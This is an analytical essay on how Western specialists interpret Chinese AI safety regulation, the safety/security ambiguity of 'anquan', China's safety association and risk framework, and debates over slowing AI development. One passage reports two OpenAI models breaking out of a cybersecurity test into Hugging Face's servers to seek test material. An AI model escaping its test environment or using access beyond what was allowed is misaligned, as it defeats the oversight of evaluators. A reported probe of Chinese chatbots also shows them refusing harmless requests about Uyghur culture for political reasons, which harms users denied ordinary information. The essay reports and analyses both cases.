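# How Western China specialists judge Chinese thinking on AI safety and the prospects of convergence

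## Who the analysts are and how they read Chinese AI policy

China adopted its first major binding regulation on algorithms in December 2021 and by mid-2026 had more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations. Officials draft these rules in Chinese, and scholars, companies and journalists debate them in Chinese beforehand. Western governments and AI laboratories therefore depend on a small group of specialists who read the originals. These specialists disagree about whether people in the Chinese system worry about frontier AI risk, meaning large-scale danger from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. They also disagree about whether that worry is similar enough to the Western one for the two sides to act on it.

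Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer direct the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. They publish long papers based on Chinese-language sources and fieldwork. Singer also convenes Track II dialogues, in which American and Chinese experts meet without representing their governments. Their *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) is a typical paper, a history of policy since 2017 in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind.

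DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, has published translations of Chinese technology policy with commentary since 2017. When regulators released draft rules for chatbots on April 11, 2023, DigiChina published an English version the next day. The project is still active, and its recent work includes a forum of specialists on the new national plan, DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) researches AI and national security and keeps a catalogue of translations, and outsiders can request additions. It is also still active, and CSET's *Reports* page lists an annual report dated March 31, 2026. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has also studied how rival states share safety technology, writes the weekly ChinAI newsletter. According to MacroPolo's *ChinAI Newsletter Archive*, each issue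 contains translations or detailed summaries of Chinese policy documents, research papers and industry reports, with context.

Readers of a translated policy document need its context as much as the English text. Chinese standard-writers published a draft standard on training data for generative AI in April 2024, and CSET translated it in November 2025 as *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*. In a note, the translators warn that China had issued a final version in April 2025 but that they had found no public copy of the full text. Anyone who quoted the translation as "the Chinese standard" would be quoting a superseded draft. Machine translation doesn't provide such warnings or flag stock phrases with a political history. Even Beijing's own English versions sometimes differ from the Chinese.

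One word causes more trouble than any other. *Anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", and Chinese writers need not choose. In 2018 Xi Jinping said that China must "ensure AI is safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable"; the brackets are Sheehan's. With "safe", Xi sounds like a Western safety researcher, worried about machines that hurt people or slip out of human control. With "secure", he is asking for systems that hackers, foreign suppliers and political opponents cannot turn against the state. Context sometimes settles the matter and often does not, in which case "safety/security" is the honest rendering. CSET's translators took that way out with the training-data standard, describing as "safety and security rules" what the Chinese title calls an *anquan* specification. The English title of the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding list of risks and countermeasures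 from September 2025, has only "safety". (A version 3.0 followed in September 2026, according to zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index of official documents.)

### Working backward from the finished rule

In 2023, most American commentary on Chinese AI rules either dismissed them as meaningless, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) can ignore its own laws, or used them to make a political point, as when Senator Chuck Schumer warned against letting China "write the rules of the road". In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) objected that neither approach looked closely at the regulations. He proposed to reverse engineer them by breaking the finished text into its terms, concepts and requirements and tracing where each came from.

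The phrase "algorithmic recommendation", for example, is unusual enough that Sheehan could trace it through Chinese state media. In the follow-up paper, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Sheehan treated the frequency of a term in state-run newspapers as a rough gauge of party interest. Mentions were rare until late 2016, then multiplied. Many of the articles discussed the technology's risks, and several attacked Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. ByteDance's founder had just told a business magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief. In September 2017, the website of the *People's Daily*, the party's flagship newspaper, ran three critical articles on three consecutive days. Four years later, the phrase appeared in the title of a regulation.

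That regulation, on recommendation algorithms, was the first of three that Sheehan analyzed. It obliges platforms to promote content in line with "mainstream value orientations", lets users switch off personalized recommendations, and restricts price discrimination. It also protects workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. The second, which officials signed in November 2022, covers "deep synthesis", the use of AI to create or alter text, images, audio and video. It bans fake news and requires labels on synthetic content that might mislead. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the signing, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, decided it needed a third regulation. Its April 2023 draft on generative AI required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard that no language model developer knew how to meet.

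All three regulations rely on the algorithm registry. A provider whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilize people must file an entry, including a self-assessment of the algorithm's *anquan*, within ten business days of starting the service. The CAC publishes only a short version of each entry, but Sheehan found a user manual on the registry's website with screenshots showing that providers must also list their training datasets and say whether the input data include biometric features. Chinese registries of this kind normally just create a record. With chatbots, regulators began to withhold acceptance until a model satisfied them, which made the registry work much like a licensing system. A draft standard of October 2023 added pass marks for a model's answers on sensitive subjects. Singer and Sheehan report 64 generative AI services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

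Sheehan inferred three main goals from the texts and from conversations with Chinese policy actors. The overriding goal is to make the technology serve the CCP's agenda, above all control of information and the political stability that the party believes depends on it. The second is to deal with AI's effects on people's lives and work. Sheehan thinks observers overlook this goal, and insists that the academics and technocrats who pursue it are "genuinely grappling" with the problem, within tight political limits. The third is to help China lead the world in developing and using AI.

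Sheehan added an auxiliary goal to these, leadership in *governing* AI, which he rated a "nice-to-have". There is good evidence for that low rating. China began by regulating recommendation algorithms, which barely figured in the global debate, and the regulation never uses the term "artificial intelligence". A government seeking international prestige would be unlikely to start there. Chinese policy advisers had also hoped to study the European Union's AI Act first and saw going ahead of it as a disadvantage.

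### The policy funnel, and how deepfakes became deep synthesis

Sheehan models the policymaking process as a "policy funnel" with four layers: the real-world roots of a problem, the ideology of Xi Jinping and his party, the "world of ideas" in which people debate remedies, and the bureaucracies that draft the text. Proposals "pinball" between layers rather than moving straight from top to bottom, and the importance of each layer varies from case to case. The deep synthesis regulation passed through all four layers.

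Real-world roots are the changes in technology, business or society that create a problem, along with the economic and political conditions that limit what the state can do about it. In February 2019, for example, an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" put one actress's face onto another's in a clip from a 1994 television series, and the clip went viral. By April a legislative subcommittee had proposed amendments to the civil code that banned such misuse of a person's likeness. In August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and by November the CAC had hastily issued a rule on audiovisual content.

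The second layer, Xi's worldview and party ideology, determines what counts as a problem. Little ideological argument was needed in the case of fabricated video, because the threat to a controlled information environment was obvious. By contrast, it had taken a campaign of editorials to explain why recommendation algorithms offended the party.

In the world of ideas, scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over definitions and remedies. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, hoped to make a lot of money from AI-generated media and had good reason to fear a rule with "deepfake" in its title. In May 2020 its in-house think tank argued in a report that "deepfake" was an "amateur and unscientific" label for all AI-generated content and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The think tank acknowledged the risks of fraud and disinformation, surveyed American and European bills,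 and urged governments not to rush. Sheehan found no use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media before the report.

The bureaucracies turn such ideas into law. The CAC had already asked an industry alliance in early 2019 to study deepfakes. In December 2020, seven months after Tencent's report, the party's Central Committee put them on a legislative list, still under the old name. By the time the CAC published its draft in January 2022, the name had changed. Such a draft usually goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, then out for public comment, and then back to the ministries. Two ministries co-signed the final version of this one.

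Sheehan calls it "a mystery" how Tencent's term got into the draft. The company may have lobbied for it, or the drafters may have picked up a phrase already in circulation, so the sequence of dates establishes the term's origin but not Tencent's influence. The result was not entirely good for the company either. Regulators had been thinking mainly about face swaps, but Tencent's report advertised a wider range of uses, and the regulation ended up covering all of them, including generated text.

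Stories like this one are part of why Sheehan rejects the common assumption that Xi decides everything. Xi does intervene closely in some fields. He personally tied himself to the zero-COVID policy and decided to cancel the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the finance company affiliated with Alibaba. Sheehan saw no sign that Xi was similarly involved in the AI rules. State media often credit Xi with directing policies, but they did not do so for these rules. The rules also lacked the hard-line manner of his known interventions, and many provisions could be traced to academics and think tanks. In this account, Xi sets the direction, as with the 2018 remark about *anquan*, and no official will contradict him, but others fill in the details.

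The first two reasons rest on a lack of evidence, which is weak support because much of the drafting happens in private. The third is stronger because people with direct knowledge confirmed one instance of it. Advisers to the drafters told Sheehan that the protections for workers came from a September 2020 magazine exposé about food-delivery couriers, who ran red lights to meet the short delivery times set by their apps. Those protections can't be traced to any leader's speech. Still, the finding concerns rules made between 2021 and 2023, when AI was a lower priority for the leadership than it is now.

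### How the forecasts fared

Sheehan wanted the method to predict new rules as well as explain old ones. The 2023 paper appeared on July 10, while the draft generative AI rules were still under discussion. Sheehan described the requirement of truthful output as potentially impossible to meet and reported a lively argument about how to keep control of content without crushing a young industry. Later that month, the CAC and six other bodies issued a much less strict final version. Sheehan had not quite predicted this, but he had identified the right layer of the funnel. Scholars had held roundtables and published proposed amendments, the search company Baidu had lobbied quietly, and the final text reflected many of their suggestions. Singer and Sheehan later gave at least as much weight to the first layer. ChatGPT had convinced Chinese leaders that they were behind, and youth unemployment had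 reached 21.3 percent that June.

Sheehan's larger forecast, about a comprehensive AI law, was less accurate. In June 2023 China's cabinet, the State Council, announced that it would begin preparing such a law. Sheehan expected a draft in late 2023 or 2024 and then six to eighteen months of revision, which would have produced a law by mid-2026 at the latest. He reasoned from precedent, since China had regulated the internet piecemeal for years before it passed the Cybersecurity Law of 2017.

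As of November 2026, China has no dedicated national AI law. In March, the head of the legislature's standing committee promised more research on AI legislation while naming other laws planned for that year, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). In May, the State Council pledged to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported, but the bills named in Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) did not include one on AI. On November 3, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the promise and noted that China still had no dedicated national law on AI. Three days later, the legislature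 closed a session in which it adopted laws on corruption and Antarctica and ratified the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), but passed no AI law.

The delay and the softer chatbot rules have the same cause. Singer and Sheehan place both in a period when economic recovery and catching up with American companies mattered more to Beijing than tidy legislation. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), Sheehan uses the Chinese catchphrase "small, fast, flexible" to describe the approach that replaced the law, in which Beijing issues narrow regulations quickly and leaves the details to technical standards. The 2023 paper had described that style accurately but assumed it was a step toward something bigger. Given the promises of 2026, it may still be one. So far,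 the paper's method has been better at identifying who shapes a rule and what they are arguing about than at predicting when Beijing will act, because a shock in the first layer can upset any timetable drawn from the other three.

### Four meanings of convergence

Much of the Western interest in these rules is about whether China and the West are converging on AI, and analysts use "convergence" to mean at least four different things. The first is *shared concern*, where influential people in both countries fear the same outcome, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The second is *similar rules*, where both governments impose similar obligations on developers, whatever their reasons. The third is *compatible tests*, where evaluators in one country can understand and rely on results from the other. The fourth and most demanding is *coordinated action*, where each side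 does something because the other has agreed to do it too, such as warning of an accident or slowing the development of the most capable models.

Countries' AI rules can converge with little shared concern behind them. While the CAC was consulting experts on its first algorithm regulation, one of them pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. The public part of the Chinese registry looks much like it, with a short account of each algorithm's purpose and workings. But New York's directory is meant to help citizens monitor government agencies, while the Chinese registry covers private companies, and the state sees far more of each filing than the public does. Two governments could also fear the same accident, yet write quite different laws about it and refuse to tell each other when one occurs.

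## The case that Chinese concern about dangerous AI is real and growing

Until about 2023, specialists could not tell whether Chinese scientists and officials shared the Western fear that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found "mounting evidence" that they did. He argued only that the concern was shared, and still thought a binding international agreement "a long shot". He traces the concern from a few elite scientists around 2020 to a decision by the party leadership in July 2024.

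Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory and a dean at Peking University, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. Such a system might use each improvement to itself to make the next, until it was far beyond human understanding. Gao and his coauthors called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Western researchers had argued the same for years, but the paper caught Sheehan's attention because of Gao's position. Gao sat on several high-level advisory bodies and was then the only scientist who had led the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, in a study session on AI.

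In September 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published six ethical norms for AI, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan considers this the first hint that the scientists' worry had entered policy. But the norms were not binding and came from a single ministry, and the binding regulations of the next year still dealt mainly with content control.

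More senior people spoke up after ChatGPT appeared, most importantly Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, during a long career in the United States, and his undergraduate program at Tsinghua has produced founders of leading Chinese AI companies. In October 2023 he, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others published a paper on extreme risks. They mentioned the possible "marginalization or extinction of humanity" and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another coauthor was Xue Lan, who had chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms. Yao has been just as blunt at home, telling the audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

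In April 2026 Yao was in London for the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series he helped found in 2023. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), reported that the participants signed a statement on AI-driven cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. They warned that, on current trends, groups with little technical skill could have some of a state's cyberattack methods within a year.

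Sheehan thinks a handful of worried professors is better evidence about government policy in China than in the United States, because academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies and the country's technology executives are less eager or able to lead public debate. But the professors don't all agree. At the same 2024 conference, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Bowen Zhou, the head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, called for research to shift urgently toward safety.

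China's top leadership adopted the phrase about human control, in almost the same words as the ministry's norms, in October 2023, when Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international AI governance. A few weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier AI risk from a summit in Britain. Sheehan did not treat the signature as proof of concern. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had often complained that others might shut them out of international rule-making, so Beijing had reason to sign whatever it thought of the risks.

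### One clause in the Third Plenum decision

A domestic document is harder to explain as diplomacy. In July 2024 the party's leaders held their Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years to set economic and social policy. Their decision included the task, in the official English translation, to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Chinese word is again *anquan*, which the decision does not define. On its own, the clause could refer to censorship, hacking or machines that escape human control.

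Sheehan tried to work out the clause's meaning from its placement. It appears in a long section on national security, in a subsection on "public security governance" that is largely about emergencies. The subsection covers disaster prevention and relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological hazards, then calls for stronger cybersecurity immediately before turning to AI. A separate section deals with AI-generated content. Sheehan therefore said "with confidence" that the clause was not about content control, and that the leadership seemed to have in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to an industrial disaster or an epidemic.

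This reasoning rules out content control as the meaning, which matters a great deal because content control had been the main purpose of every binding Chinese AI rule up to then. But it doesn't show that the drafters were thinking about loss of control. Cybersecurity is mentioned alongside, so they may just as easily have feared that somebody would hack an AI system that runs a power grid.

Official commentaries made matters less clear. In the explainer that accompanied the decision, the party mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", none of which seems catastrophic. An op-ed in the *People's Daily* came much closer to Western usage by calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable. But its author was a senior official in Jiangsu Province, whose views differ from those of the people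 who wrote the clause. Sheehan called the picture "mixed" and concluded that only the government's next steps would clarify it.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

He also said which steps to look for. One would be for regulators to require the kind of safety tests that several Chinese laboratories already ran. A stronger one would be a Chinese equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had just founded to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Rumors of such a plan circulated throughout 2024, and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai put up websites presenting themselves as the Chinese institute.

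The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and party documents. It is a coalition of existing organizations, so the government did not have to choose a winner among them. The members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. One of these two bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little on AI, and Singer and colleagues suspect it may be there to represent the interests of industrial development.

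Many of the people involved appear earlier in Sheehan's account. The leading experts include Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi, a Chinese Academy of Sciences professor who has warned the UN Security Council about extinction. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the association in Paris and in a newspaper article, though its website does not list her. Singer and colleagues describe these people as "genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks and call the launch a significant victory for them.

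They are more doubtful about the government's motives, and think it mainly wanted a seat in international discussions. The association mainly represents China abroad, and it also advises the government. As of June 2025 it had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. The association's website was only in English. The association does not test models itself. Some of its members do, including for whether a chatbot would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear.

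The association's English and Chinese documents also differ in small ways. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one. In the English version of its founding initiative, the association calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the Chinese version, it names the same risks but calls only for early warning of such systems, without mentioning thresholds.

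Sheehan's stronger sign did appear, but without the testing that had made it a strong sign. By creating an institute that tested Chinese models, the government would have shown that it was willing to risk embarrassing Chinese companies. Creating CnAISDA carried very little risk, so the association is better evidence that worried experts have official backing than that officials share their worry.

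Two months after the launch, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and included a plan for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that the CnAISDA group may have influenced this. The plan has lasted. Zhang Hongshi's (2026) *People's Daily* article of December 1, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, quotes Xi repeating the same three measures in a July 2026 speech, along with the old phrase about keeping AI under human control. Zhang, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, lists "system loss of control" among the risks without explaining the term.

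### Framework 2.0

The most detailed Chinese account of these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards, published it with the national computer emergency response center. Both bodies are under the CAC. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that the acknowledgments also name leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. They read the framework as a record of what China's AI policy community thinks and a preview of future standards.

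The drafters list nearly thirty risks and pair them with technical countermeasures. They still cover political content, privacy and discrimination, and they now also discuss falling demand for human labor. They fear that terrorists could use AI systems to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and they single out "retrieval-augmented generation", in which a model looks up documents before it answers. They propose keeping such sensitive material out of the training data. Sheehan and Singer consider the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern training gives models knowledge with military uses.

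The document is the first authoritative Chinese text to treat open models, which anyone can download and modify, as a source of risk. A flaw in a popular base model can spread to every product that developers build on it, and criminals can retrain open models for their own purposes. The subject was awkward for the drafters because Chinese companies publish many of the world's leading open models. They proposed little beyond better assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found "unsatisfying".

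A new appendix to the framework lists loss of control first among its principles. The drafters want humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and propose "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They don't explain how an emergency switch would work against a system that was trying to avoid it, which many Western researchers consider the hard part of the problem. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an expert commentary on the framework, nevertheless considered its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes, because it brought "existential risks" into policy considerations.

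The drafters' intended audience is some evidence of whether they meant any of this. A text for Chinese regulators and engineers is more likely to reflect what its drafters believe than one for foreigners, which could be diplomacy. The official English translation, the call for countries to share information on threats, and the first version's link to Xi's global initiative suggest a foreign audience. But Sheehan and Singer conclude that the audience is mainly domestic. The CAC released the framework during China's annual cybersecurity week, a local event. At the UN General Assembly the following week, Chinese diplomats instead presented a vague plan for international cooperation on using AI.

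Sheehan and Singer also argue that the framework produces rules. Four months after the first version came out in September 2024, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. This is a good argument about the framework's audience but a weaker one about frontier AI risk. The finished standards they mention cover labels on AI-generated content, an old concern of the CAC. Their account doesn't show that the passages on weapons or loss of control had yet led to a requirement for any company.

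Sheehan and Singer acknowledge that the framework is not binding, that China's tests for frontier AI risk lag behind American ones, and that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They also expect content control to keep its priority. But they argue that Chinese officials, by working through countermeasures in detail, may be giving substance to talk about safety that had been mostly symbolic.

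### Pacing and the "intelligence explosion"

A call to slow AI down is stronger evidence of concern, because slowing down requires a sacrifice. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* printed such a call from Zeng Yi, one of the scientists behind CnAISDA, in a dialogue with one of the paper's commentators, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence"). Zeng said that the current method of training models on human feedback would probably fail with a superintelligent system. He thought it better to slow down slightly and make safety solid than to rush humanity into irreversible danger. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the dialogue in English under the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". Zeng directed his appeal mainly at the developed countries with the most advanced technology, which made it easier for a party newspaper to print.

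The official response was hostile when an American made the appeal. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay in favor of pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development. He argued that America could slow down only as far as its lead over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party" allowed. To protect that lead, he asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese "distillation", training a model on the outputs of a better one. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Some Western observers concluded that China had rejected all cooperation on safety.

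Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, disagree. They found that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about what Amodei had said of China and barely touched on pacing. Earlier events support their view. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had said that safety might require a slowdown. Chinese media reported this, but no official statement followed. Sheehan and Zhuang argue that when a proposal comes with an attack on the party, Chinese officials will always respond to the attack.

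Sheehan and Zhuang found skepticism outside official channels. Many Chinese commentators questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work, as American critics did. In private conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community told them of growing concern about frontier AI risk and an interest in pacing as one response. These conversations are the most encouraging part of the article but also the hardest to check, because the sources are unnamed. People who talk to an American think tank are also probably more worried than their colleagues. Sheehan and Zhuang caution that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing".

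Three days before they published, *Qiushi*, the party's journal of theory, ran *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") under the byline Qing Yuan (2026). Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and risks could arise that threaten human survival. Gao had made essentially the same argument in a research paper five years earlier.

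*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Sheehan called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post also gives two reasons for caution. Some Chinese readers take the key phrase, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), in the looser sense of a "burst" of intelligence, which doesn't imply a machine that improves itself, and the article may express the journal's view rather than a change in policy. The looser reading would weaken the link to Gao's argument, but not the warning about survival, which doesn't depend on that phrase.

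The sentence is also a small part of a long article. It ends a paragraph on cross-border risks, after deepfakes of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing gives much more space to the gap between rich and poor countries and to unnamed states that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, and does not call for slowing down. *Qiushi*'s website revisited the article on November 27 in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Working Together for a Just and Reasonable System of Global AI Governance"), which includes the need for human control and "red lines" but omits the threat to survival. The omission probably means little, because the later piece is about remedies.

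The idea that models are slipping their constraints drew on a recent incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two of its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"?* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), told *Qiushi*'s online readers that more and more people now saw loss of control as a real risk. Zhong blamed the incident partly on America's market-led approach and its neglect of safety, but added that refusing to develop AI was never the right response.

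Almost every official Chinese text on these dangers includes some version of that last point. Sheehan noted in 2024 that policy advisers often quoted an old party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Xi made the point in July 2026 by comparing AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. A *Qiushi* commentator (2026) explained in *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* ("Let the Fine Horse of AI Run Both Fast and Steadily") that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is reckless. The commentator discusses steadiness in terms of biased algorithms, narrow information feeds and the abuse of personal data, and does not mention human survival.

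## The case that the same words hide different aims

The *Qiushi* commentator's examples of steadiness would not surprise the skeptics, who argue that Chinese officials and companies use the vocabulary of AI safety for a program whose main purpose is political control. Alex Colville made this case most directly in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Colville responded by name to Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

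Colville did not accuse Chinese scientists of pretending, and supported talks with them about catastrophic risks. But Colville objected that the party sets the limits within which they and their companies work, and that part of what the party calls safe is dangerous by the standards of freer societies. Some Western lists of AI catastrophes include governments that use AI to manipulate what people know and think. Colville cited one by Benjamin Hilton, an AI safety strategist. If Hilton is right, content control is itself a danger as well as a rival meaning of *anquan*, and a chatbot may pass a Chinese safety test because it does something that Western researchers fear.

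### One pledge, two readings

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the commitments. A month later, in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) wrote that they showed "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in both countries on the need for safeguards.

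Singer compared the text with the commitments that most leading Western developers, and only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In both documents, companies promise to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for security. Some phrases are identical, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

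But the Seoul signatories also promised to define red lines, levels of dangerous ability that a model should not reach, and to plan what they would do if one did. The Chinese signatories made no equivalent promise, though they went further on data security and open-source models. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to revive the economy with AI. The two groups agreed on procedures much more than on red lines, which are the part of such a pledge that could force a company to stop.

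Singer and Colville agree that a Chinese industry pledge depends on the state, but they draw opposite conclusions. Singer considers the industry ministry's backing a strength, because earlier pledges from the same industry alliance prepared the way for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Colville reasons that if the state decides what the pledge means, one should look for the state's definition in the security standard for generative AI that the CAC released in spring 2025.

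### Thirty-one risks and 2,000 questions

Under that standard, which took effect on November 1, 2025, developers must filter their training data and guard against 31 "main safety and security risks". Some would be familiar to a Western tester, but the first ones listed are violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity, promoting extremism and endangering national security. Each developer must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, in every language its service supports, and update it at least once a month. A company must meet these requirements and file its model with the CAC before it can legally launch the model.

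Colville found sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies had helped write and that sellers had marketed as a supplement to the standard. According to these samples, calling for human rights can threaten state power, Taiwan's democratization undermines national unity, and a work of public art can be a form of terrorism. The samples are not part of the standard, but they suggest how people close to the drafting understood it. An initial draft of the technical document behind the standard mentioned frontier AI risks, including AI that deceives people or helps produce biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard left these long-term risks out.

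Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the pledge contributed to the standard, as did two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Colville concludes that the standard is probably a fair guide to what the signatories meant by "safety". That goes a little too far, because companies have to work with the CAC whatever they privately think, and the pledge came from a different part of the government. But the overlap is a good reason to be careful with the word "red-teaming", since when a Chinese developer reports red-teaming its models, much of the work may be checking their answers about Taiwan.

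To show the effect, Colville asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some and also praised official efforts. When asked about Taiwan's democratization, Zhipu's model denied that any had taken place.

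These answers show that political limits can affect a harmless request from a foreigner, and that the limits differ between developers. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because chatbots vary their answers between attempts, and Colville reported no repeat trials and no Western models for comparison. The test also covered only content control, so it isn't evidence of whether the same three companies check if their models would help somebody make a nerve agent.

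Better evidence for the skeptics comes from CAICT, the think tank that announced the pledge. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from a Beijing safety organization, summarizes a report CAICT published in November 2025. CAICT's researchers acknowledged that foreign tests tend to concentrate on frontier AI risk, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. They gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because they thought it was unlikely soon, though it would be very severe. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites a July 2026 study in which two research groups found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements.

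### Borrowed safety and a slower road

A company can also take the danger seriously but leave the work to others. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese firms are more intent on AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe. He described them as "fast followers" that believe American laboratories are dealing with the hard problems of security and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) and "think they can piggyback on that work".

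This is one analyst's impression, given in an interview without a Chinese source for the last point. The strategy would make some sense, since American researchers publish a good deal of their alignment work, but it makes less sense as the gap closes. Colville, who has since moved to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), discusses a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute in ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*. The British institute estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones in offensive hacking ability by as little as four months, and both of the open models it tested were Chinese. A four-month lag leaves little time for a competitor to solve a safety problem and publish a solution that also works on a different model.

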